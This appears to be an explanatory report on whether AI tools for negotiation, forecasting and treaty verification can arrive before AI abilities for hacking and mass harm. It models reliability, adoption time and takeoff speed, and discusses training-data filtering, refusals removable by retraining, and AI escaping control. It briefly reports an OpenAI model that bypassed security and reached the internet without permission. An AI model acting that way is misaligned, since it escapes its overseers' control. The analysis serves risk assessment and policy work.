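The first is better data. People could collect records of expert negotiations, catalogue mistakes in past decisions, or write tests that score an AI mediator. If targeted work can advance some abilities ahead of others, progress in coordination will depend on data like this. If abilities mostly improve together, the next general model will supply most of the benefit anyway, though good data will remain useful when the models change. Existing tests are badly lopsided. Of the fifteen or so that Epoch AI used for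 cybersecurity, only one was explicitly about defence.

Scaffolds have already put AI forecasting six to twelve months ahead of where models alone would put it. If a new model overtakes an older scaffolded system, the builder can usually regain some of the lead by putting the new model into the same scaffold, but unfortunately attackers can build scaffolds too.

Forethought also wants to influence how AI companies use their computing power. As AI takes over more research, someone has to decide which problems it works on first. That choice could matter a great deal even if a single general ability underlies all the others, because a model equally capable of improving inspection equipment and improving the next model will make more progress on whichever job it gets. But a few companies make the decision, and a better model is worth more to them than better inspection equipment.

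The last method is to remove obstacles to adoption, and the general factor hardly affects it. Norvia and Palen could agree now on who would run an AI mediator, who could read its records and how either side could withdraw, then install a suitable model when one exists. In the invented case of the AI inspector, the two parliaments argued for five years after the inspector worked, so starting that argument early could save far more time than any scaffold.

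Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that much of this effort could be wasted. If donors pay for a negotiation tool, companies may invest less in one. Automation may soon make the same work very cheap, or a new kind of AI may replace the old one, as happened with earlier translation software. The paper argues that a brief lead can still be enough if it comes at a crucial time, and it recommends areas that markets neglect or that need slow work with people. Treaty verification fits that description well, but because it is so far behind, a brief lead is least likely to be enough there.

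Faster work on useful tools might also speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks this effect would be small for something like a negotiation tool, which is far from the core of AI research. It might attract investment to the field, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work.

Slowing the dangerous abilities could also help the coordinating ones arrive first. Forethought gives this approach lower priority because it makes enemies and needs wide agreement. If one investor stays out of a risky project, for example, another can step in. By contrast, anyone can start building a useful tool without permission.

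### A ban with exceptions

Many plans for an international AI project would give it control of all training above some threshold of computing power. In a newsletter note that it describes as work in progress, Forethought proposes limiting this control to training runs above the threshold that also aim at certain abilities, chiefly automating AI research or chip design, or creating things like engineered pathogens.

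Companies could keep training large models for other purposes. Governments would encourage the most helpful systems, such as those for forecasting, policy advice and finding agreements, by offering grants or prizes, or by promising to buy systems that met a set standard. The note calls these abilities "artificial wisdom". It argues that rivals would have less reason to race if they could share the benefits, and that a country can gain when its adversary gets a better system for finding deals that benefit both sides.

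Enforcement would depend on few companies being able to afford such large training runs. Inspectors could test models during training, and some could work inside the companies. The note compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work without precisely listing every kind of fraud.

The general factor is the proposal's biggest problem. A company might train an enormous model for forecasting and find that it is also very good at AI research. Forethought admits that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with some further training. A reader of the note also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around the ability to do AI research. Much of AI research is ordinary programming, which companies will want to keep selling.

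The exceptions could still be worth having if useful systems can be built on models below the threshold. Forecasting offers some hope that they can. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes several projects that trained small, freely available models to forecast much better, though most didn't match the best models of the time. Mantic trained one with 120 billion parameters that matched Gemini 3 Pro, then a leading model, in a test on past questions. But such models may keep falling behind the leading ones if general capability continues to rise above the threshold.

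### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers could instead try to weaken one dangerous ability directly, by taking the relevant text out of the training data:

1. Specialists list the topics to exclude, such as methods for making a pathogen more infectious.
2. They train a small model to recognise documents about those topics.
3. The small model scans the whole collection, and the developer removes what it flags.
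4. The developer trains the main model on the rest.
5. Testers compare its answers to dangerous questions with its answers to ordinary science questions.

Filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A model that is only trained to refuse still has that knowledge, and anyone who can download and retrain the model may be able to remove the refusals.

The filter will make mistakes. Suppose a collection has a billion documents and 100,000 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would miss 1,000 dangerous documents and remove about 10 million harmless ones. Losing 1 per cent of the text would hardly affect the model's general ability, but the false alarms would probably be concentrated in subjects like virology, so the model might become noticeably worse at helping with vaccines.

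Models that do well on ordinary science questions normally do well on weapons-related ones too. This doesn't prove that the two kinds of knowledge are inseparable, because developers have mostly trained models on everything they could find. Filtering weapons-related material out of the training data tests this directly. If a filtered model did much worse on the dangerous questions and just as well on the rest, the two kinds of knowledge would be separable in practice.

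Even when filtering keeps a dangerous fact out of a model's training data, the model can sometimes work it out from general principles, and a model with web access can look it up. Someone who already has the dangerous documents can give them to the model or retrain it on them. So filtering would hinder a novice more than a well-equipped laboratory.

Filtering training data works best against dangers that depend on specialised facts, as some biological ones do. A developer could remove manuals on breaking into computers, but a model that understands programs well enough to repair them also knows a good deal about how to attack them. The social skills that serve both mediation and manipulation are even harder to filter, because people reveal their fears and wishes in nearly everything they write. Models learn to work around obstacles more from practice on long tasks than from documents. Filtering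 would therefore do least about hacking and autonomous action, where AI has recently advanced fastest.

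## Does harm need less reliability and fewer participants than cooperation?

Harm usually needs less reliability and fewer participants than cooperation. A single attacker who can keep trying has to succeed only once, while an AI arms inspector has to be right almost every time and needs two governments to let it in. But there are large exceptions for both harm and cooperation. A biological attack takes a long chain of steps and may allow few attempts, and a forecast can help one government even if it is sometimes wrong and the rival government never hears of it.

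### Repeated tries and long chains

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An AI system that breaks into a network 30 per cent of the time, roughly as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's first simulated network attack, has a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. By contrast, the chance of completing k steps in a row, with no second chances, is

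pᵏ

so a system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes a 20-step job only 36 per cent of the time.

| Success rate per try or step | At least one success in 10 tries | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Practically never |
| 30% | 97% | Practically never |
| 80% | Practically certain | 1% |
| 95% | Practically certain | 36% |
| 99% | Practically certain | 82% |

In the invented power grid case, the gang's system failed nine times out of ten. With 22 attempts, the gang would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

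Whether the attempts are independent matters a great deal here. METR found that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would almost always be enough. With the pattern METR found, even a hundred attempts would solve only about two-thirds of the tasks, because trying again doesn't help with tasks the model can't solve.

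An attacker who doesn't care whom he attacks can try another target if his system fails against the first. If two-thirds of companies are vulnerable to the system, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of three chosen at random is. But a spy who wants the files of Palen's defence ministry can't switch to another target.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres that comply and two that don't. An AI inspector wrongly reports a breach at 1 per cent of the compliant sites and detects 90 per cent of the violators. On average it raises 10 false alarms and 1.8 true ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

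1.8 / (1.8 + 10) ≈ 15%

The inspector is right about 99 per cent of the compliant sites, but about 85 per cent of its accusations are wrong because compliant sites far outnumber violators. Better detection would hardly help, since even if the inspector caught both violators every time, only 17 per cent of its accusations would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1 per cent to 0.18 per cent.

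A second inspector could recheck every site the first one reports. If the second inspector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 94 per cent of the alarms that both inspectors raised would be true. But if a site sets off the first alarm because it runs an unusual but permitted program, the same program may well set off the second.

Attackers rarely have to worry about false alarms of this kind, since they find out quickly whether they got in.

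### How unreliable are AI agents now?

METR's task horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success give some idea of how much shorter a task must be for a model to do it fairly dependably. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent and about four hours at 80 per cent, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a proportionally wider gap for that model on an older version of METR's tests, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of almost 11.

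The formula for chains explains part of this. If a long task were simply a row of equal, independent steps, the ratio between the two horizons would be

ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1

A reader's comment under the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives 3 as the lowest plausible ratio for this reason, and 5 to 6 as the usual one. The real ratio is larger because the steps aren't independent. A model tends to get most of the steps right if it has understood the problem and most of them wrong if it has misunderstood it, so it completes some very long tasks and fails some short ones.

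We can convert the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons into a delay. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at much the same pace as these two. If the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one, it has to double twice to reach the 50 per cent horizon's current length. That takes about eight months at 4.2 months per doubling, the rate that AISI calculated from METR's data. If the 50 per cent horizon is 11 times as long, it takes about 14 months. So if a harmful task and a helpful task are equally hard, but the harmful one needs 50 per cent success and the helpful one 80 per cent, the harmful one becomes practical roughly a year earlier. An inspector that needed 99 per cent would become practical even later, but nobody has measured how much later.

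These figures are uncertain for the longest tasks. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*). It has since added much longer tasks, in an update whose title says that abilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to a second-hand account by Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

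Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a test requiring only 50 per cent success doesn't measure reliability at all. That is a fair objection for anyone who wants to use an AI as an inspector, since an inspector has to be reliable. But a gang that can attack the same network every night can do harm with an AI that fails half the time.

AI agents seem to do worse on real work than on the tests. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In March the figures were 23 and 13 per cent. From this and similar data, Naam calculates 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is approximate because it includes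 his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. METR's update also included open-ended work, and its staff judged that none of the tests AI models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Hacking a computer resembles METR's tidier tasks, while advising a minister is more like the messy work inside OpenAI. The reliability gap between hacking and diplomacy may therefore be wider than the gap between METR's two time horizons.

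The most careful study of the problem is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 in airline customer service. They ran every task five times and scored consistency separately from accuracy. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is

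(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that approves the same refund on three attempts out of five scores 0.04.

Over those 24 months accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when a tool stopped working, yet many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. The newest models judged their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. The study used only two tests and one scaffold for each, so a better scaffold might produce better results.

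Inconsistency is a bigger problem for cooperation than for attack. An AI inspector that gives different verdicts on the same records can't settle a dispute, but an attacker can still use a model that breaks in on only two runs out of five.

### Catastrophes need long chains too

Breaking into one company isn't a catastrophe. Mass harm would usually take many steps, and the formula for chains applies to the attacker too. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of completing each of twenty steps has a 1.2 per cent chance of completing them all. Ten full attempts would raise that to only 11 per cent, and would take five years if each took six months in a laboratory.

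An attacker's chance of finishing depends heavily on whether he can repeat a failed step without starting again. If he can try each of the 20 steps up to three times, each one succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time, and his chance of finishing rises from 1.2 to 85 per cent. A novice whose cells die can grow more in a week or two. But he may be able to release a pathogen only once before the authorities start looking for him.

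Being caught limits the number of tries. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance c of getting the attacker stopped for good, and he otherwise continues until he succeeds. His overall chance of success is

p / [p + (1 − p)c]

If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success (p), an attacker who keeps trying has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding before he is caught when one failure in five gets him caught (c), and a 46 per cent chance when half of them do. Defenders can therefore greatly reduce an AI-assisted attacker's chance of success by noticing more of his failures, even if they can't make his AI less capable. Nobody was watching the simulated networks that AI models have beaten, so we can learn little about c from those results.

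Some cooperative work tolerates many failures. The Habermas Machine drafts many group statements and discards nearly all of them before anyone sees them, so it needs only one good draft. A negotiator's assistant can do the same with opening offers. The reliability a task needs depends on the consequences of failure, and failures in an attack often have few consequences for the attacker because someone else bears the damage.

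### People can catch mistakes

An assistant doesn't have to be very reliable if a competent person checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues say this is why AI coding assistants are widely used. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find AI agents useful even when they are unreliable. Their agents complete fewer than half of the longer tasks unaided and often need close supervision, but the median researcher's spending on them rose from $1,500 a day in September 2026 to $2,400 in October, according to TechRadar.

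The AI inspector is also an excellent filter for human inspectors. Although 85 per cent of its accusations were wrong, it cut the number of suspicious sites from 1,002 to about 12, few enough for a human team to visit them all. American and Soviet negotiators in 1963 were arguing over a similar number of unexplained tremors. This works only if nobody treats the system's accusations as proof and the compliant states accept about ten unnecessary visits. But the system would still miss at least one of the two violators 19 per cent of the time, and human inspectors wouldn't correct that, because they would visit only the sites it flagged.

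Human checking also has limits. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. A minister can see that a draft clause is missing inspection dates, but can't see that a forecast of 30 per cent should have been 50 per cent.

For work without human checks, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, separate scores for things like rule-breaking and recovery from errors, and minimum results fixed before the tests begin. This is a sensible procedure that governments could borrow. Norvia and Palen would find it much easier to agree on a maximum false-alarm rate before either knew which sites the system would flag.

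### One actor or all of them

In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a problem that gets worse as more people become able to act.

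Their model has N actors, each deciding alone whether to do something that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone. The action has a true value V, but each actor sees only V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the result looks positive. If V is negative and each actor has a chance p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

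Suppose an action's true value, V, is −1, and the actors' errors in estimating it are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial, but with five actors there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one does. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

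The curse doesn't require bad intentions, though bad intentions obviously make things worse. If twenty actors each have a 2 per cent chance of using AI to cause serious harm, whether by malice or by mistake, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Joint adoption has the opposite problem. If five governments each have an 80 per cent chance of accepting a shared AI mediator, the chance that all five accept is

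0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The odds of harm from actors who are each 98 per cent safe are the same as the odds of cooperation among governments that are each 80 per cent willing.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when anyone can block an action, as when every signatory has to ratify a treaty. The most pessimistic party then decides the outcome. If V is +1 and the errors are as before, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of five governments rejects a treaty that would benefit them all.

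Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who defied the majority, and that following their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission to argue that unilateral action has mostly done good. Perhaps it has, but a record of whistleblowers and inventors is a poor guide to actions that could kill millions of people.

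*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* raises a different objection, that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw affecting any group of agents. Actors who know about the curse can correct for it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefits is at least one standard deviation of its estimation error above zero. This correction works for careful scientists who disagree about whether to publish a result, but a criminal gang has no reason to make it.

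### When the actors influence one another

Both 33 per cent figures assume that each party decides independently, which is seldom true. If the twenty actors always made the same choice, the chance of harm would fall to 2 per cent, and if the five governments did, the chance of joint adoption would rise to 80 per cent.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each actor has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, and in the tenth, a year of crisis, each has an 11 per cent chance. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that someone causes harm falls from 33 to 25 per cent. Similarly, if the governments are each 95 per cent willing when relations are warm and 65 per cent willing when they are tense, and the two are equally likely, all five accept 44 per cent of the time. Correlation between actors therefore makes harm less likely and cooperation more likely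 than if they acted independently, which narrows the difference between the two. It also concentrates the danger in the crisis years, when several actors may do harm at once.

Rivals' willingness to cooperate can also move in opposite directions. If five governments take equal turns at being ahead in AI, and only the one ahead refuses to join, each is willing 80 per cent of the time but all five are never willing at once.

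Sometimes refusing is in a government's interest. Alex Capri, a lecturer quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, describes the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give an example in which each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

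They reject this account because racing also endangers the racer, for instance through AI that escapes control or a war to prevent its completion. If those dangers cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to, say, 2.5, the problem changes. A side that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q should hold back too if

3q ≥ 2.5q + 2(1 − q)

which means that q has to be at least 80 per cent. Now each side would prefer restraint if it could be confident enough of the other. Anything that raises Norvia's confidence from 60 to 85 per cent changes what Norvia should do, and Norvia can get some of that confidence from its own satellites and forecasts, without asking Palen to adopt anything.

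### What happens in practice

Companies have been quicker to use AI agents under supervision than to let them work without it. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record METR score won't by itself persuade American companies to give up that supervision. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI. But governments sometimes deploy AI before it is reliable, as New York City did with a chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

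Unreliability delays the adoption of AI most where nobody checks the result and the user is held responsible for it. Attackers do check their results and aren't held responsible for them, which helps explain why they took up AI tools before rival governments adopted any shared system.

Developers have tried to reduce the number of potential attackers, N in the formula, by restricting access. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first, and limited the help that GPT-6.2 Astra gives with hacking. If three actors instead of twenty can use a dangerous ability, and each still has a 2 per cent chance of doing harm, the total chance falls from 33 to 6 per cent. If a thousand people later get the same ability from a model that anyone can download, and each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of doing harm, the total chance rises to 63 per cent. Downloadable models may match Astra's hacking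 ability during 2027, so restrictions may help for months rather than years. They also don't prevent accidents inside AI companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Restricting access may also make it harder for rivals to share a tool. A government won't readily confide in a model that it can't examine and that its rival's companies control. Even if the models are honest, rivals would still have to agree on whose to use, since different developers' models split the surplus differently.

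People who work with both the American and Chinese governments have accordingly been setting more modest goals. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a grand agreement might be the wrong way to approach China, and suggested sharing good practice in cybersecurity and cooperating against terrorists' misuse of AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two countries wouldn't have to adopt measures jointly, but each would remain exposed to the other's mistakes.

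### Which tools need the other side's consent?

The four coordinating abilities differ a good deal in what one party can do with them alone.

| Ability | Useful to one party alone | Needs the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Planning for risks; estimating whether a rival will keep a deal | A forecast that both sides accept as a basis for terms |
| Bargaining | Preparing offers; negotiating on one's own behalf | A counterpart willing to talk and then honour the deal |
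| Mediation | Rehearsing drafts against a simulated opponent | Both sides confiding in the same system |
| Treaty verification | Analysing satellite pictures, chip purchases and whistleblowers' reports | Sensors, network taps or an AI inspector inside the other side's sites |

AI forecasting hardly depends on other countries adopting it too. A government could use forecasts to avoid a disastrous miscalculation without telling anyone. Bargaining needs a counterpart, but one country's diplomats can use AI while the other's negotiate without it.

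Mediation that relies on both sides' secrets does need both sides to adopt it, as does verification inside a rival's data centres. These two abilities also have the least evidence of reliability. On-site verification is the harder of the two, because the parties can discard a mediator's bad draft, while a false accusation may end the agreement.

Some shared tools, though, could be useful before everyone joins. If a mediator needed only three of the five governments, and each were 80 per cent likely to join, the chance of getting enough of them would be 94 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if it needed all five. Designers could therefore gain more by making a tool work for part of the group than by making each government slightly more willing to join. However, three governments with excellent means of cooperating could use them against the other two. A commenter under Lizka Vaintrob's post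 notes that outsiders would have a strong incentive to block such collusion, but they would have to see it coming and be able to coordinate themselves.

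## How does the speed of AI progress change the time available?

If AI becomes good at coordination first, that only helps if people have time to adopt it before AI becomes capable of catastrophe. Faster AI progress shortens that time, and governments don't speed up nearly as much as AI models do. At the pace of 2026, even a fairly good lead could last only eight months, less time than most governments would need.

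### Turning a lead into months

Suppose an AI mediator becomes good enough for Norvia and Palen once AI systems can do tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, and AI can help someone cause mass harm once it can do tasks of 32 hours. Mediation then has a lead of two doublings. The time the two governments have with a working, adopted mediator before the danger arrives is

W = L × D − A

where L is the lead in doublings, D is the number of months each doubling takes and A is the number of months the governments need to adopt the mediator. If W is negative, the danger arrives before they have finished.

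| Months per doubling | Value of a two-doubling lead | Time left if adoption takes 12 months | Time left if AI speeds up half of adoption | Time left if AI speeds up all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 8 months | −4 months | −1.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 1 | 2 months | −10 months | −4.9 months | 0.3 months |

The length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months on METR's long-run average, and has doubled roughly every four months since late 2024. Nobody has measured one-month doublings, but they could happen if takeoff, the move from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that, were very fast. If adoption then took 12 months, mediation would need a lead of 12 doublings, so the mediator would have to be ready when AI could do only 28-second tasks.

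The last two columns assume that AI shortens some of the work of adoption in proportion to the doubling time. AI could plausibly speed up drafting the rules, testing the software and training the staff. It would help much less with holding an election or a ratification vote, or with getting a suspicious general to trust the result. If AI doesn't speed up half the work, only the seven-month pace leaves any time.

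In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also expect laws and democratic procedures to fall behind if AI accelerates. They add that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which those elites could use to capture institutions. Faster AI could then make adoption slower or worse.

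The model assumes that both abilities depend on the same general progress, that doublings take a constant time and that the danger begins as soon as the dangerous ability exists. It also assumes that governments wait for a working mediator before they start adopting it, though they could start earlier. If Norvia and Palen did six months of the work in advance, they would have two months left at the four-month pace instead of being four months late.

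### Could AI speed up its own development?

AI that does AI research could make each doubling quicker than the last. Suppose the next one takes four months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The first two take 7.2 months instead of 8, which hardly matters. But the first ten take about 18 months instead of 40, and the total for all future doublings is only

4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

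Real progress would hit some limit before then. But this kind of acceleration would be much worse for slow projects, such as putting new monitoring circuits into chips, than for tools that are nearly ready.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen once AI could do all AI research by itself. Developers could soon run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. These would improve the software, which would make them better researchers, and so on. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. From past data, Forethought concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in its model is enough for progress to keep accelerating despite this. AI could then become dramatically more capable within months, without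 any new chips.

This might not happen, because a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments the automated researchers can run at once, and training each new model can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress, but thinks more efficient algorithms could make experiments and training runs faster over time.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. In simplified form, their condition is

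a × b × c > 1

where a is how strongly algorithms improve in response to research effort, b is how much a better model adds to that effort, and c is how strongly better algorithms raise a model's capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that a is about 1 and c about 6.5, so b has to be at least 0.15. In other words, a model that scores one point higher would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

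The best available figures suggest a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure is probably lower. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

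However, the threshold is uncertain because it depends on a, whose value comes from assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The paper also cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold or 2.5-fold each year. With tenfold growth, a would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent that Anthropic's reports imply. With 2.5-fold growth, the threshold would rise to about 18 per cent. In a note from METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

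Forethought's argument is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, because the argument is about what would happen after full automation, while the estimate measures the effect of AI that still works alongside people. Progress could also speed up without being self-sustaining, since companies keep buying chips and hiring staff.

### Signs of acceleration, and of limits

AI companies now use AI in research far more than at the start of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June, levelled off into July and then climbed steeply to roughly $600 by late August. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not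 how much it helps them. Anthropic provides more direct evidence by comparing research decisions made by AI and by people. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

The main doubt is whether AI can keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think today's agents find only the easy improvements, like a robot that reaches only the lowest apples.

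AI may also improve some parts of the work and leave others as slow as before. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining part.

Shortages of chips, data or money could also slow AI progress, as could politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that the paper cites.

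An acceleration limited to certain skills might be the worst outcome for coordination. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, and expect it mainly in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. It would change how far coordination skills are ahead of dangerous ones, as well as how long a doubling takes. Suppose mediation needs two more doublings and hacking needs four, and each doubling takes 4 months. Mediation arrives after 8 months and hacking after 16. If AI research instead makes hacking progress four times as fast while mediation continues at the same pace, hacking arrives after 4 months, which is 4 months before mediation.

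### Is there a good time to use these tools?

The safety-tax argument suggests that the deadline for good coordination comes later than AI's first dangerous ability. A safety tax is the extra effort a developer needs to keep a system safe. It may be fairly low for early AGI, because a system about as capable as a person would struggle to build its own power base or secretly run a leading research laboratory. It may also be low once the technology is mature, because researchers would know how to design safe systems. The tax would peak in between, when AI is somewhat superhuman and people still don't know how to control it well.

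Coordination could help developers devote enough effort to safety. If safety takes half of a developer's effort when it is most demanding, a company that does this alone will fall behind its rivals, but companies that all agree to do it can keep their relative positions. Tools for reaching and checking that agreement have to arrive before that point. Safety could also require more effort at that point than it needs to if AI automates capability research before safety research, which seems likely because progress in capability is easier to score.

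This pattern is a reasonable guess, but it applies only to AI systems that get out of control. A person who wants to use AI to make a pathogen has no reason to wait for the peak, so the earlier deadline still applies to misuse.

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith makes a related argument about a "sweet spot", a period in which AI can greatly help with safety research, risk assessment and restraint but can't yet overpower humanity. The faster AI progresses, the shorter this period is. If it covers three doublings, it lasts a year when each doubling takes four months, and three months when each takes one month. The sweet spot might not exist if the work people most need from AI requires systems that are already too dangerous.

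The forum post *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* is more optimistic. It says language models are good at gathering messy information, making sense of it and passing it to people who need it. For example, a software company might have AI watch how its developers fix bugs and advise the next person who has the same problem. Many improvements like this could transform how people work together before AI can do things like hacking or bioengineering, which would need different abilities, according to the post.

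AI has since improved at hacking faster than this argument suggests. A commenter under the post had pointed out that AI could practise hacking against itself. Another commenter expected coordination problems to be among the last to be solved, since people have long worked hard on them. The author also expected privacy concerns to limit coordination tools, and rival governments would have more secrets to protect than a software company.

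### Slowing down to buy time

If the available time is too short, developers could try to lengthen it by slowing down. Several did so in 2026, mostly without a formal agreement. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and stop overtaking. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security and reached the internet without permission. That month, Amodei called for AI companies, including his own, to slow their work.

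On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. He said that no security incident prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company may extend the delay, but its smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time.

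At four months per doubling, six weeks is only about a third of a doubling. Even that much time is available only if nobody else reaches the same level first.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law with a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Suppose every new model doubles AI's ability, and developers need each model to build the next. If w is the wait in months, a two-doubling lead is worth

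2 × (D + w)

months. At four months per doubling, a 14-day wait lengthens the lead from 8 months to about 9, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 14. At one month per doubling, a 90-day wait lengthens it from 2 months to 8. A fixed wait therefore makes the most difference when progress is fastest, which is when governments most need the time. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would carry on with the research during the wait.

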